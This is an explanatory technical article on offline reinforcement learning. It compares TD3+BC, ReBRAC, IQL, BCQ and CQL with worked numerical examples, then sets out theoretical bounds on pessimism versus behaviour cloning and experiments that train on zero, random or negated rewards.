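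The only other change was to rescale every feature of the state to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which helped a little. Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard collection for offline learning. The tasks involve simulated running and hopping robots and give a reward at every step. Each dataset is scored on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert. Summed over the 15 datasets, TD3+BC scored 979, CQL 764 and behaviour cloning alone 595, although the CQL code they ran scores lower than CQL's published results. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, compared with over four hours for CQL. Without the cloning term, performance collapsed on nearly every dataset except some of those with random data. Values of α from 2 to 3 worked equally well, while 1 and 4 were worse on some tasks.

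The cloning term applies only in recorded states. Once the policy reaches other states, nothing in the loss constrains its actions. Fujimoto and Gu suspect this explains why the returns of a single trained policy varied widely between evaluation runs, for TD3+BC and every other offline method they tested. TD3 trained online did not show this variation.

The equivalence with CQL(H) no longer holds here, and the two kinds of method behave differently in practice. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) rebuilt eight algorithms in one framework and ran them on 26 tasks. Methods that constrain the policy carried over better from one kind of dataset to another, while those that lower values generally did worse on data recorded throughout an earlier agent's training.

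### What one wasted step is worth

Suppose the only reward is 1, given at the goal. A state n steps from the goal has value γⁿ, and wasting a step reduces this to γⁿ⁺¹, a drop of 1% at γ = 0.99. In a state with an average Q-value, λQ is 2.5, so the wasted step raises the actor's loss by 0.025. The behaviour-cloning penalty cancels the benefit of avoiding that step if the policy's action must differ from the dataset action by 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, since the squared difference is then about 0.025.

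If the useful action is further than 0.16 from the recorded one, moving all the way to it makes the total worse. The policy may still move part of the way. If the two actions are 1 apart and the value rises evenly between them, the best compromise is 0.0125 from the recorded action, just over 1% of the way to the useful one, so in practice the policy is a behaviour clone.

The pull towards better actions is weakest in the states farthest from the goal. If the recorded states are spread evenly from 0 to 200 steps from the goal, their mean value is 0.43, but the value at 200 steps is only 0.13. Avoiding a wasted step there lowers the loss by only 0.008, and the cloning term cancels that gain if the policy's action differs from the recorded one by 0.09. Next to the goal, avoiding a wasted step lowers the loss by 0.058, and it takes a difference of 0.24 to cancel the gain.

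Small losses of value also add up over a route. If the robot in the data wastes every other move on a 100-step route, it takes 200 steps, and the value of the starting state falls from 0.37 to 0.13. The actor's loss doesn't reflect this total because it compares actions one state at a time, and in each state the better action still improves the value by about 1%.

None of this is specific to sparse rewards. A runner that earns the same reward at every step also loses 1% of its value if one step earns nothing, so the 1% comes from the horizon. But if the recorded action is an irreversible mistake that leads to a dead end, avoiding it gains the full 2.5, enough to outweigh the penalty for an action difference of 1.6. TD3+BC at its default weight can therefore correct a fatal action much more easily than a wasteful one, provided that the critic has learned to tell them apart.

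### Penalising the critic as well: ReBRAC

TD3+BC's critic takes no account of how far the policy will depart from the data later on. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added that cost in a method called ReBRAC. The actor maximises Q(s, π(s)) − β₁ · (π(s) − a)², with the Q-values normalised as before, and the critic's target becomes

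r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − β₂ · (a′ − â′)²)

Here a′ is the policy's action in the next state and â′ is the action recorded in the data for that state. BRAC, an older method, used a single weight for both penalties, whereas Tarasov and colleagues tune β₁ and β₂ separately.

The critic's penalty is part of a bootstrapped target, so it accumulates along the route, as CQL's does. The earlier 50-step route was worth 0.605. If the policy differs from the data by a squared distance of 0.1 on each of the 50 moves after the first, the discounted penalties total 3.9β₂, so a β₂ above about 0.15 would cancel the goal's entire value. A smaller β₂ can still help because it lowers the values of plans that rely on unsupported actions many steps ahead, which an actor penalty in the current state does not do.

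Tarasov and colleagues tuned both ReBRAC and TD3+BC. On 18 datasets from the running robots, ReBRAC averaged 81.2, compared with 70.3 for TD3+BC. ReBRAC also uses deeper networks, layer normalisation in the critic, larger batches for these tasks, and a higher discount factor in mazes, so the second penalty accounts for only part of the gain.

### Implicit Q-learning

TD3+BC and ReBRAC both use their critics to evaluate the policy's own action, which the data may not contain. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this by training a second network, V(s), to estimate how good a state is using only recorded actions. Its backup target is r + γV(s′), so no unsupported action enters the target.

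IQL fits V as an expectile of the recorded actions' Q-values, weighting the squared error by τ when a Q-value is above V and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, and IQL only evaluates the behaviour policy. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the maximum Q-value that Q-learning uses, but taken over only the recorded actions.

How close V gets depends on how common the best action is. The formula for the expectile gives these results for square 3, where 20% of the recorded moves are right, and for the first ten states of the 50-step route, where 10% are:

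| τ | Value of square 3 | Share of the goal's value left after ten rare choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 42% |

Raising τ is the obvious remedy, but Kang and colleagues found that a high τ reduced IQL's total score on the running tasks by 16%.

After learning the values, IQL trains its policy by weighted cloning. It weights each recorded action in proportion to exp(w · (Q − V)), where w is a chosen constant, so better actions count for more. Ideally, the trained policy is the behaviour policy multiplied by these factors. For an action with 10% probability in the behaviour policy to overtake one with 90%, its factor must be more than nine times as large, so w times the difference in their values must exceed 2.2. With τ = 0.9, a w of about 3 is enough in the last of the ten states. In the first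 state, which little of the goal's value has reached, w would have to be about 1,900. The difference in values also depends on the scale of the rewards, which may be why IQL lost 17% of its score when Kang and colleagues left out its reward normalisation.

The setting τ = 0.5 corresponds to one-step reinforcement learning, which evaluates the behaviour policy and then improves on it once. For one type of critic, *A Connection between One-Step Regularization and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a link between this approach and penalising Q-values, and predicts that the two are most alike when the penalty's weight is 1.

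### Frequency and support

Most of these methods keep the policy close to the action frequencies in the data, as the weighted cloning step shows most clearly. *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (Khan, Nahim and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for a policy that maximises value with a Kullback–Leibler penalty as the behaviour policy times exp(βQ), rescaled to sum to 1. If an action with a 1% share of the data has a Q-value 0.004 higher than one with a 99% share, it becomes the more probable action only when β is over 1,100.

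A support constraint requires only that the data contains an action often enough to judge it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) alongside their analysis of untried actions, and its version for discrete actions uses this kind of constraint. It trains a clone and allows any action whose probability under the clone is at least a set fraction of the most likely action's. It then takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

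In square 3, east is a quarter as common as north, and south has a probability of zero. A threshold of 0.1 rules out south and allows east, which BCQ then chooses for its higher value, however rarely the behaviour policy took it. The same threshold allows all ten rare choices on the 50-step route, where the right action is one ninth as common as the wrong one. No penalty accumulates, so the route keeps its full value. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude the right action in both places. A support constraint thus replaces a gradual penalty with a cutoff, which can still exclude rare good actions if it is too high.

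Beeson and colleagues tested versions of BCQ, CQL and IQL in a maze where the robot moves by switching up to 15 thrusters on or off. When only 10% of the transitions in the data came from an expert, CQL and IQL still learned policies at or near expert level. BCQ could not reliably match even behaviour cloning, although its constraint is looser in principle. Beeson and colleagues do not isolate the cause. BCQ's threshold for excluding unlikely actions may have removed the expert's actions, or it may have excluded too little, since random play gives every action some support.

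The difference between frequency and support is clearest when the data contains two good answers. Khan and colleagues give the example of a small grid where some runs pass a trap on one side and others on the other. No run enters the trap, but a policy that averages the two routes goes straight into it.

A squared-error cloning term can draw the policy to an action that never appears in the data. If −1 means steering left and 1 means steering right, and each makes up half of the data, a policy that outputs x has an average squared error of x² + 1. This error is lowest at x = 0, between the two actions. Copying either good action raises it from 1 to 2.

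The critic could prevent this if it assigned a low value to going straight. With λQ equal to 2.5 on either side and 0 in the middle, going right scores 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 and going straight scores −1, so TD3+BC would train the policy to go to one side. But no recorded action goes straight, and a network trained on high values on both sides may well predict a high value in between. If λQ is also 2.5 there, going straight scores 1.5, more than going to either side. ReBRAC's critic penalty uses the same squared distance, and a policy that outputs a single Gaussian has the same problem when it must cover actions on both sides.

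Discrete actions avoid the averaging, because a softmax can give half its probability to left and half to right, with nothing in between. This is one advantage of the short lists of actions that Luo and colleagues learn for each state. Khan and colleagues likewise train a policy that switches between discrete actions instead of changing gradually from one to another.

### The ceiling on cloned policies, and a way to raise it

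Even with a perfect critic and only one good action, a cloning term keeps the policy from reaching that action if the recorded action is different. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for the TD3+BC loss with any finite λ. At the best action, the slope of the Q-value is zero but the slope of the cloning term is not, so moving back towards the data lowers the loss.

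The same paper tests the theorem on a one-step problem with two-dimensional actions. The best action is (0, 0), the value falls with the squared distance from it, and the data clusters around (2, 2). Policies trained with squared-error, Kullback–Leibler and likelihood cloning terms all stopped between the two points, with the likelihood version closest to the optimum. For the squared error, the stopping point can be calculated as (2, 2) divided by 1 + λ. If the data is tightly clustered, TD3+BC's default gives λ = 2.5/8, or about 0.31, and the policy stops near (1.5, 1.5).

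The theorem doesn't give the size of the shortfall in a real task, and it assumes each state has one recorded action. When a state has several, the squared error pulls the policy towards their average, so noise spread evenly around the best action does no harm. The argument also doesn't cover every regulariser. On the 50-step route, CQL took the right action every time when α was small enough.

The simplest way to raise the limit that cloning places on performance is to weaken the cloning term as training proceeds. *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models* (2024) uses a weight that runs from 1 (pure cloning) to 0 (pure optimisation of the Q-values). The cloning term was the only addition needed to train large models stably. A high weight makes an expensive first run safe, and the weight can be reduced later during fine-tuning.

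Proximal Action Replacement (PAR) can replace the recorded action in the cloning term with the output of a slowly updated copy of the actor. From halfway through training, it compares the two actions for each recorded state and clones the one that lies closer to the direction in which the critic's value rises. Because the critic may be wrong about unfamiliar actions, PAR gives less weight to a replacement whose Q-value is far from the state's typical value, relative to the spread of values there.

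On nine datasets from the running robots, PAR raised TD3+BC's average from 75.3 to 87.7 and IQL's from 77.0 to 82.0. The gains were largest on data with many poor actions, which is consistent with the theorem. Dropping recorded actions that pointed away from higher value raised TD3+BC's average to only 78.7. Replacing actions without the protective weight gave 74.3, slightly worse than no replacement.

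That weight shrinks for surprisingly good actions as well as for overestimated ones. The values in square 3 have an average of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.36. At the setting PAR used in mazes, a correct proposal to go east would have a weight of 0.02. The cloning term would then barely pull the policy towards either action, and the choice would depend on the critic.

In sparse-reward mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot must find a distant goal, PAR raised IQL's average score from 57.1 to 70.8, but TD3+BC's only from 0.2 to 2.0. In a simulated kitchen, TD3+BC's score rose from 0 to 20.0. Replacing the cloned actions therefore does little to fix whatever makes TD3+BC fail in the mazes. PAR chooses replacements by following the critic one transition at a time, so it cannot find better actions where the critic has not learned which actions are better.

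## What theory predicts for sparse rewards, and tests of the prediction

Conservative Q-learning and behaviour-cloning terms penalise an action according to its share of the data. Most theoretical work on offline reinforcement learning concerns a different penalty, which grows with uncertainty about an action's value and shrinks as examples accumulate. This penalty has strong guarantees, which also predict when a conservative method should beat cloning on tasks whose total reward is at most 1.

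### Penalising uncertainty

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, explain the idea with a single choice among slot machines. One machine always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.25. Suppose a record of 1,000 plays contains 980 on the steady machine and one on each of 20 others. The chance that at least one of those 20 plays paid out is 99.7%. If one did, a learner that picks the machine with the highest recorded average will choose one that paid 1 on its only recorded play, and will earn, on average, half of what it could have.

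The remedy is to subtract a penalty of √(log(2K/δ) / 2n) from each machine's average, where K is the number of machines, n is the number of recorded plays of that machine, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ = 0.001, the penalty is 2.31 after one play and 0.07 after 980. The lucky machine now scores −1.31 and the steady one 0.43, so the learner picks the steady one. Each score is a lower confidence bound, which means the machine's true value exceeds it with high probability.

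Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this to tasks with many steps. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the backup for every state and action, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and takes the action with the highest result. Γ has to be a valid error bound: with high probability, no estimated backup may be wrong by more than Γ, at any state, action or step. The learned policy's return then falls short of the best policy's by at most

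2 · Σ E[Γ(s, a)], summed over the steps of the best policy's own path

The factor of 2 arises because an estimate can be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. Uncertainty off the best path does not enter the bound. A plan that the data barely covers may look good by luck, but the subtraction brings its estimated value down to its true value or below, so the algorithm cannot choose it through luck alone. Jin and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a linear structure, no method can reduce the error from uncertainty about the best path by more than factors that depend on the horizon and the number of features.

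The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one. If the data lacks the shortest route but covers a longer one well, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as a policy that takes the longer route. Rashidinejad and colleagues state this result for the slot machines. The guarantee does not apply to conservative Q-learning with a fixed α, because its penalty does not shrink as the dataset grows.

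### The concentrability coefficient

How much the guarantee is worth depends on how well the data covers the best policy. The concentrability coefficient C* is that policy's largest coverage ratio at any state and action:

C* = max d*(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d* is the best policy's share of visits and μ is the data's. In the seven-square maze, counting every move equally, C* depends on the recorded runs:

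| Runs in the dataset | C* |
|---|---|
| 100 along the direct route | 1 |
| 80 into the dead end, 20 from side entrance B | 3.75 |
| 99 into the dead end, 1 from side entrance B | 75 |
| 100 into the dead end | infinite |

C* compares single moves, not whole runs, so it need not grow with the number of rare choices. On the fifty-step route, where ten correct actions each have a 10% share in their state, C* is 10 if the data visits every state equally often, and it would still be 10 if the route needed only one rare choice. Importance sampling, which estimates a policy's return by reweighting complete recorded runs, does much worse because each rare choice multiplies a run's weight by 10, so a successful run would need a weight of ten billion. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this problem the curse of horizon. Value functions can avoid it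 because many different runs pass through the same states.

For the slot machines, the pessimistic learner's expected loss shrinks as √(C*/N), where N is the number of recorded plays, and no method can guarantee a faster rate when C* is at least 2. When C* is below 2, the best machine accounts for more than half of the plays, so choosing the most-played machine works better. This method ignores the rewards, yet its expected loss falls exponentially in N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength achieves the best rate in both cases. As the penalty grows, the pessimistic learner ends up picking the most-played machine, so extreme conservatism again amounts to behaviour cloning.

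Their bound for sequential tasks is much weaker. For returns of up to H, where H = 1/(1−γ) is the horizon, it contains H⁵ under a square root. Rescaling the returns to at most 1 reduces the H⁵ to H³, which is a million at γ = 0.99.

### Bounds for a task with one reward

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, reduce H³ to H for tasks in which no run can earn more than 1 in total. A task that rewards success once meets this condition. They use a penalty that depends on how variable the outcome is:

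b(s, a) = √(V·ι/n) + √(r·ι/n) + ι/n

V is the variance of the next state's estimated value, r is the average recorded reward, n is the number of examples, and ι stands for logarithmic factors. On a route with predictable moves, V is 0 everywhere and r is 0 until the goal, so the penalty for most moves is only ι/n. With 10,000 examples of each move and ι = 10, the penalties along the 51 moves of the fifty-step route add up to 0.08. If its logarithm is also set to 10, the slot-machine penalty would add up to 1.14, more than the goal is worth.

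For comparison, Kumar and colleagues analyse a simple form of cloning. It copies the recorded action frequencies in every state the data contains and acts at random in all others. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these are the limits on how far each method's return can fall below the best policy's, with S states and N recorded transitions:

- Cloning: (C* − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N
- Conservative learning: √(C*·S·H/N) + C*·S·H/N

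The first part of the cloning bound comes from the difference between the behaviour policy and the best policy, and more data does not reduce it. The second part comes from states that the dataset happens to miss. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million transitions, the bounds are:

| C* | Cloning | Conservative learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1.002 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
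| 2 | above 1 | 0.16 |
| 10 | above 1 | 0.42 |

These are worst-case limits, and a clone may do far better than its bound, so the table does not prove that conservative learning wins in any row. For perfect expert data, where C* is 1, Kumar and colleagues prove that every method loses about S·H/N in the worst case, which rules out a worst-case advantage for conservative learning. All of that loss comes from states missing from the data, where rewards recorded in other states don't help.

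C* can exceed 1 even when the demonstrations come from a perfect expert. If a robot starts from different positions after training than it did in the demonstrations, the best policy spends its time in different states, and C* rises.

### Critical states and noisy data

Kumar and colleagues derive two predictions about when offline reinforcement learning should outperform behaviour cloning. One concerns critical states, where only a few actions are good enough. For example, a robot can reach towards an object in many ways, but it must close its fingers precisely. In non-critical states, a learner can use rewards to find out which actions are good enough, whereas a cloned policy keeps imitating one demonstrator's particular choices. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a policy encounters about one critical state per run, a method that constrains the policy can match or outperform cloning.

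The proof is less convincing than the intuition. It assumes that C* is at most 1 + 1/N, so on average the whole dataset contains less than one example of any action that the best policy never takes. But it also assumes that the dataset contains every action in every state several times. Both assumptions can hold only if the best policy takes practically every action in every state. The result also concerns a policy constraint, and Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to conservative methods.

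The other prediction concerns noisy data. Suppose the data visits every important state and action on the best policy's path with a frequency of at least b. The bound for conservative learning then becomes roughly

√(H/(bN)) + H/(bN) + √b + C*·S/N

Kumar and colleagues set b to √H/N, which makes the bound grow as √H, whereas the bound for cloning the same amount of expert data grows as H. They conclude that conservative learning on noisy data can beat cloning on perfect data when the horizon is long. Failed attempts are useful because, unlike perfect demonstrations, they show what happens after a mistake.

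Comparing √H with H shows only how fast the bounds grow with H. At H = 100, choosing b = √H/N gives a bound of at least 10, but no policy can lose more than 1. A fixed b of 0.001 gives a meaningful bound of 0.14 with 100 states and ten million transitions, as long as C* isn't enormous. With the same number of states and transitions, the bound for cloning an expert is 0.001, which is smaller because it falls as 1/N instead of 1/√N. These bounds therefore don't establish whether noisy data is better than expert data for any particular dataset.

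Cloning can also make limited use of rewards. Filtered cloning imitates only the runs with the highest returns, which shrinks the dataset. Another option is one-step reinforcement learning, which improves on the behaviour policy only once. Kumar and colleagues show that repeated improvement does better when the behaviour policy rarely takes the good actions, as in navigation, where a good route may have to be stitched together from parts of failed runs.

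### Tests in small gridworlds

Kumar and colleagues first tested the methods from their theory on three 10-by-10 grids, using a separate value for every state. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and stepping into lava ended any chance of reward. One move in ten went in an unintended direction. The first grid had a wall with a single gap that the agent had to pass through, the second had three such gaps, and the third had lava that made every state critical.

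Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the starting states matched. When only the starting states differed, conservative learning and the policy constraint did much better than cloning, and a single step of improvement fell in between. In the grid with three gaps, Kumar and colleagues also mixed in data from a random policy, and offline reinforcement learning gained a large advantage over cloning as the share of random data increased.

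These results closely match the predictions, and the tests use the methods that the theory describes. But the grids are small enough for the learner to store every value exactly, so the tests do not include the errors that a neural network would introduce.

### Tests on robots, mazes and games

The larger experiments used CQL in place of the count-based penalty, with sparse rewards throughout. The tasks included mazes for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm that had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, using camera images. In two of the three arm tasks, the robot first had to close another drawer or move an object out of the way. With expert data, the success rates were:

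| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starts in the data | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large maze, varied starts in the data | 1.3% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% |

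Untuned CQL did worse than cloning on every task except one, where the two were close. Tuning made more difference than the choice between CQL and cloning. Kumar and colleagues mainly tuned CQL by regularising the Q-network when its learned values showed signs of overfitting or underfitting, which they could check without running the policy. For the mazes, they also tried seven values of α from 0.01 to 20 and kept the smallest that did not make the Q-values diverge. This fits the earlier calculation that α must be small when a reward of 1 is distant.

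The theory cannot explain the jump from 20.8% to 55.9%, because its learner has no network to regularise, so the low untuned scores are weak evidence against pessimism itself. The tuned advantage of 2.7 points in the medium maze also does little to support pessimism, since it is well within the noise for three training runs per method. The arm tasks support it more clearly, with gains of 9 to 32 points over cloning. Both methods almost always failed in the large maze, and it is unclear from the scores whether the horizon, the critical states or the network was responsible.

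On four simulated-hand tasks with human demonstrations, tuned CQL scored at most about 7 points above or below cloning. Neither method ever moved a ball to its target. Cloning had one advantage in all these comparisons, because Kumar and colleagues reported its best checkpoint from all of training.

The noisy data made a much larger difference. For each arm task, a deliberately imprecise script produced as many runs as the expert dataset contained:

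| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 90.3% |
| Move an object first | 14.5% | 85.7% |

In the hardest task, replacing expert data with noisy data raised CQL's success rate from 23.5% to 85.7%. The method was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that failures and near misses can be more useful than further perfect runs. It is less clear how much of the 71-point lead over cloning is due to CQL, because there is no score for cloning the noisy data. The script that generated the noisy data succeeded at drawer movements 40–50% of the time and at grasps 70% of the time, so even a faithful copy of it might have beaten cloning's 14.5%.

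The Atari results offer a fairer comparison because the methods used identical noisy data. CQL beat cloning with one step of improvement by wide margins in five of seven games, and lost in Pong and Q*bert. Kumar and colleagues also report that the advantage of noisy data grew with the horizon. For the robot arm, it rose from 59 points in the 40-step task to 71 in the 80-step task. The longer task also requires an additional skill, so the longer horizon may not explain the whole increase.

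### Cloning without a horizon penalty

A well-known argument against cloning is that its mistakes multiply on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this need not happen. They study cloning with the cross-entropy loss, which they call the logarithmic loss and which is already standard practice. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state (at a given time step), and the set of candidate policies Π includes the expert, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most

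8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of recorded runs. If the only reward is a single reward of 1, R is 1 and the horizon does not appear in the formula.

The older analysis bounded the average error per step by about log|Π|/n, then multiplied by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. Until the first departure, the clone and the expert are in the same states, so this chance is the same whether the clone or the expert generates the run. The clone loses reward only in runs where it departs, and then at most R. Because the logarithmic loss adds up over a run, minimising it limits the chance of a departure to about log|Π|/n, without multiplying by the number of steps.

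The cloning bound from Kumar and colleagues grows with H, but much of the disagreement arises because their N counts transitions rather than runs. With n runs of about H steps each, N is about nH, so S·H/N becomes about S/n. The formula from Foster and colleagues gives nearly the same result for a table that stores one action per state, because log|Π| is then S times the logarithm of the number of actions.

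The bound can still depend on the horizon H through the size of the policy class Π. A policy with a separate table for every time step has H times as many entries as one with a single shared table, so log|Π| and the bound both grow in proportion to H. The same happens if a longer task passes through more states and the policy must learn each one separately. For example, a table needs ten times as many entries for a corridor of 500 squares as for one of 50, but a policy that only has to learn the rule "go east" needs no more data for the longer corridor. Foster and colleagues point out that nearly all practical imitation learning shares one set of parameters across time steps.

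This conversion also narrows the prediction about noisy data. For a fixed b, √(H/(bN)) becomes √(1/(bn)), which does not depend on the horizon. The predicted advantage on long tasks therefore follows when datasets have the same number of transitions, and so fewer runs if the runs are longer, but not when they have the same number of runs.

Foster and colleagues tested their result by cloning trained experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using tasks of different lengths. They rescaled rewards so that length alone could not change the total. The clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not increase with task length, and in BeamRider it decreased slightly.

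The theorem clearly does not guarantee success on the arm, where cloning about 5,000 perfect runs succeeded only 14.5% of the time. With R = 1 and n = 5,000, the bound falls below 1 only if log|Π| is less than about 625, which means that about 900 bits must be enough to specify any candidate policy. A network that reads camera images can represent far more policies than 900 bits can specify, although counting policies is a crude measure of such a network.

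The theorem compares the clone only with the policy that produced the data, so it doesn't show that cloning is a good choice for mixed data. If that policy is stochastic, the error shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n, but still has no factor of H for a single reward.

### Where the guarantees fail

The bounds from Kumar and colleagues assume a separate value for every state and do not extend to function approximation, where a network estimates values for states it has never seen. In that setting, good data and a network that can represent the right answer are not enough.

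A standard example has two states. State A leads to state B, B leads back to itself, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The value function has one adjustable weight w and assigns w to A and 2w to B, so it is exactly right at w = 0. Half of the transitions in the data start in A and half in B, which gives a C* of 1.98 at γ = 0.99. With bootstrapping, the target in both states is 2γw. The weight that best fits these targets is 1.2γw, so each round of training multiplies w by 1.188 and moves it further from zero. Starting from 0.01, w reaches about 55 after 50 rounds. A penalty for uncertainty would not stop this, because the data covers both states thoroughly.

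The two targets are equal, but the function can only assign B twice the value of A. Bellman completeness rules out this mismatch by requiring that the backup of every function the learner can represent is also one it can represent. Jiang and Xie stress how unusual this requirement is, since in ordinary supervised learning it is enough that the learner can represent the right function, but in reinforcement learning that often isn't enough.

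A different algorithm could solve the two-state example, such as one that chooses w to minimise the mismatch between each value and its own target, but two impossibility results apply to every algorithm. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2021), in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value of every policy is a linear function of known features and that the data covers all the features well. They show that estimating the value of one policy can still take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, prove that the number of samples required can grow with the number of states, even when the data covers all policies and the learner can represent the true values. Both results concern worst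 cases, so they do not rule out success on a given robot task.

Deep networks also break the assumption behind the uncertainty penalty. Jin and colleagues' theorem holds for any valid error bound, and *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says the remaining difficulty is finding one that is small enough. If returns are at most 1, a penalty of 1 everywhere is valid but useless. Jin and colleagues construct a useful bound for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. Their penalty is large for combinations of features that the data lacks, and with one feature per state-action pair it shrinks roughly as 1/√n. A deep network learns its features from the same data while it trains, so the proof does not apply.

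Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary network features can create false confidence, and notes that Bellman completeness can rarely be checked. As a partial test for linear models, Steier suggests fitting the values and then measuring how far they are from their backup targets on held-out data. If the errors grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate and the guarantee should not be trusted.

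## Experiments that train on false rewards

The extreme case of a sparse reward is a dataset in which every reward is 0, so the rewards contain no information about the task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies to test whether offline methods trained on such data can still outperform behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards. Some policies did far better than cloning, and in a few cases they beat policies trained on the true rewards.

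### Zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues relabelled each dataset in three ways: setting every reward to 0, drawing each reward at random between 0 and 1, and reversing the sign of the true reward, so that the robot was rewarded for doing badly. They tested CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the Decision Transformer. ATAC and PSPI train a critic to give the policy the lowest value that still roughly fits the recorded transitions. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and a target return, and has no built-in pessimism.

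The first 15 datasets came from D4RL's hopping, walking and running robots, whose true reward pays for speed at every step. "Medium" data comes from a half-trained policy, and "replay" data is everything an agent recorded while learning. These are some of the scores:

| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, negated | CQL, true | CQL, zero | CQL, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
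| Hopping, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 85.0 | 55.0 | 89.0 |
| Hopping, replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 79.7 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Walking, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 72.7 | 81.4 | 2.0 | 14.5 |
| Running, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 41.4 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 42.7 |
| Running, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 41.0 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 42.4 |
| Running, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 |

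On the medium hopping data, ATAC did better with no reward than with the true reward, and much better than behaviour cloning. On the replay data, it needed the true reward to reach expert level. On the running robot, ATAC with false rewards did about as well as behaviour cloning, or much worse when the data mixed two policies.

CQL's collapses on the hopping and walking robots look like proof that it depends on the reward, but they mostly have another cause. Before training on false rewards, Li and colleagues removed every transition in which one of these robots fell. They then trained on the true reward with the same transitions missing:

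| Dataset | CQL, true reward | CQL, true reward, falls removed | CQL, zero reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping, medium | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Hopping, replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Hopping, expert | 101.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Walking, medium | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Removing the falls caused nearly all the loss in performance, even when the rewards were correct. Li and colleagues suggest that bootstrapping becomes less stable when no transition marks the end of a run. ATAC's score on the medium walking data hardly changed, at 86.4 without the falls. The running robot's episodes never end early, so nothing had to be removed from its data, which makes it a cleaner test of CQL. On the medium data, CQL with any false reward scored within two points of cloning, so its 15-point lead over cloning with correct rewards did come from the reward.

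Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, is closer to the sparse-reward case because each task has a goal. For each of 15 tasks, Li and colleagues recorded 10 runs of a scripted policy and 100 runs of the same script with noise added. The true reward was still a dense one that tracked progress. Cloning succeeded in 71% of attempts on average, and the other averages were:

| Method | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
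|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73% | 72% | 73% | 71% |
| IQL | 69% | 70% | 63% | 56% |
| CQL | 48% | 43% | 42% | 42% |

False rewards made almost no difference to ATAC. CQL had one clear collapse that is not apparent from its average: its success rate at opening a door fell from 82% to at most 12%.

Li and colleagues tuned each method separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, and kept the settings that scored best under the true reward. A user without the true reward could not choose settings this way, and would probably get worse results.

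### How pessimism can replace a reward

The explanation is that conservative methods assign low values to untried actions, and bootstrapping carries those values back to earlier states. Even an action that is common in the data therefore loses value if it leads to states where the data stops. The policy learns to choose actions that keep it within the data, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. Behaviour cloning does not learn this, because it copies recorded actions wherever they lead.

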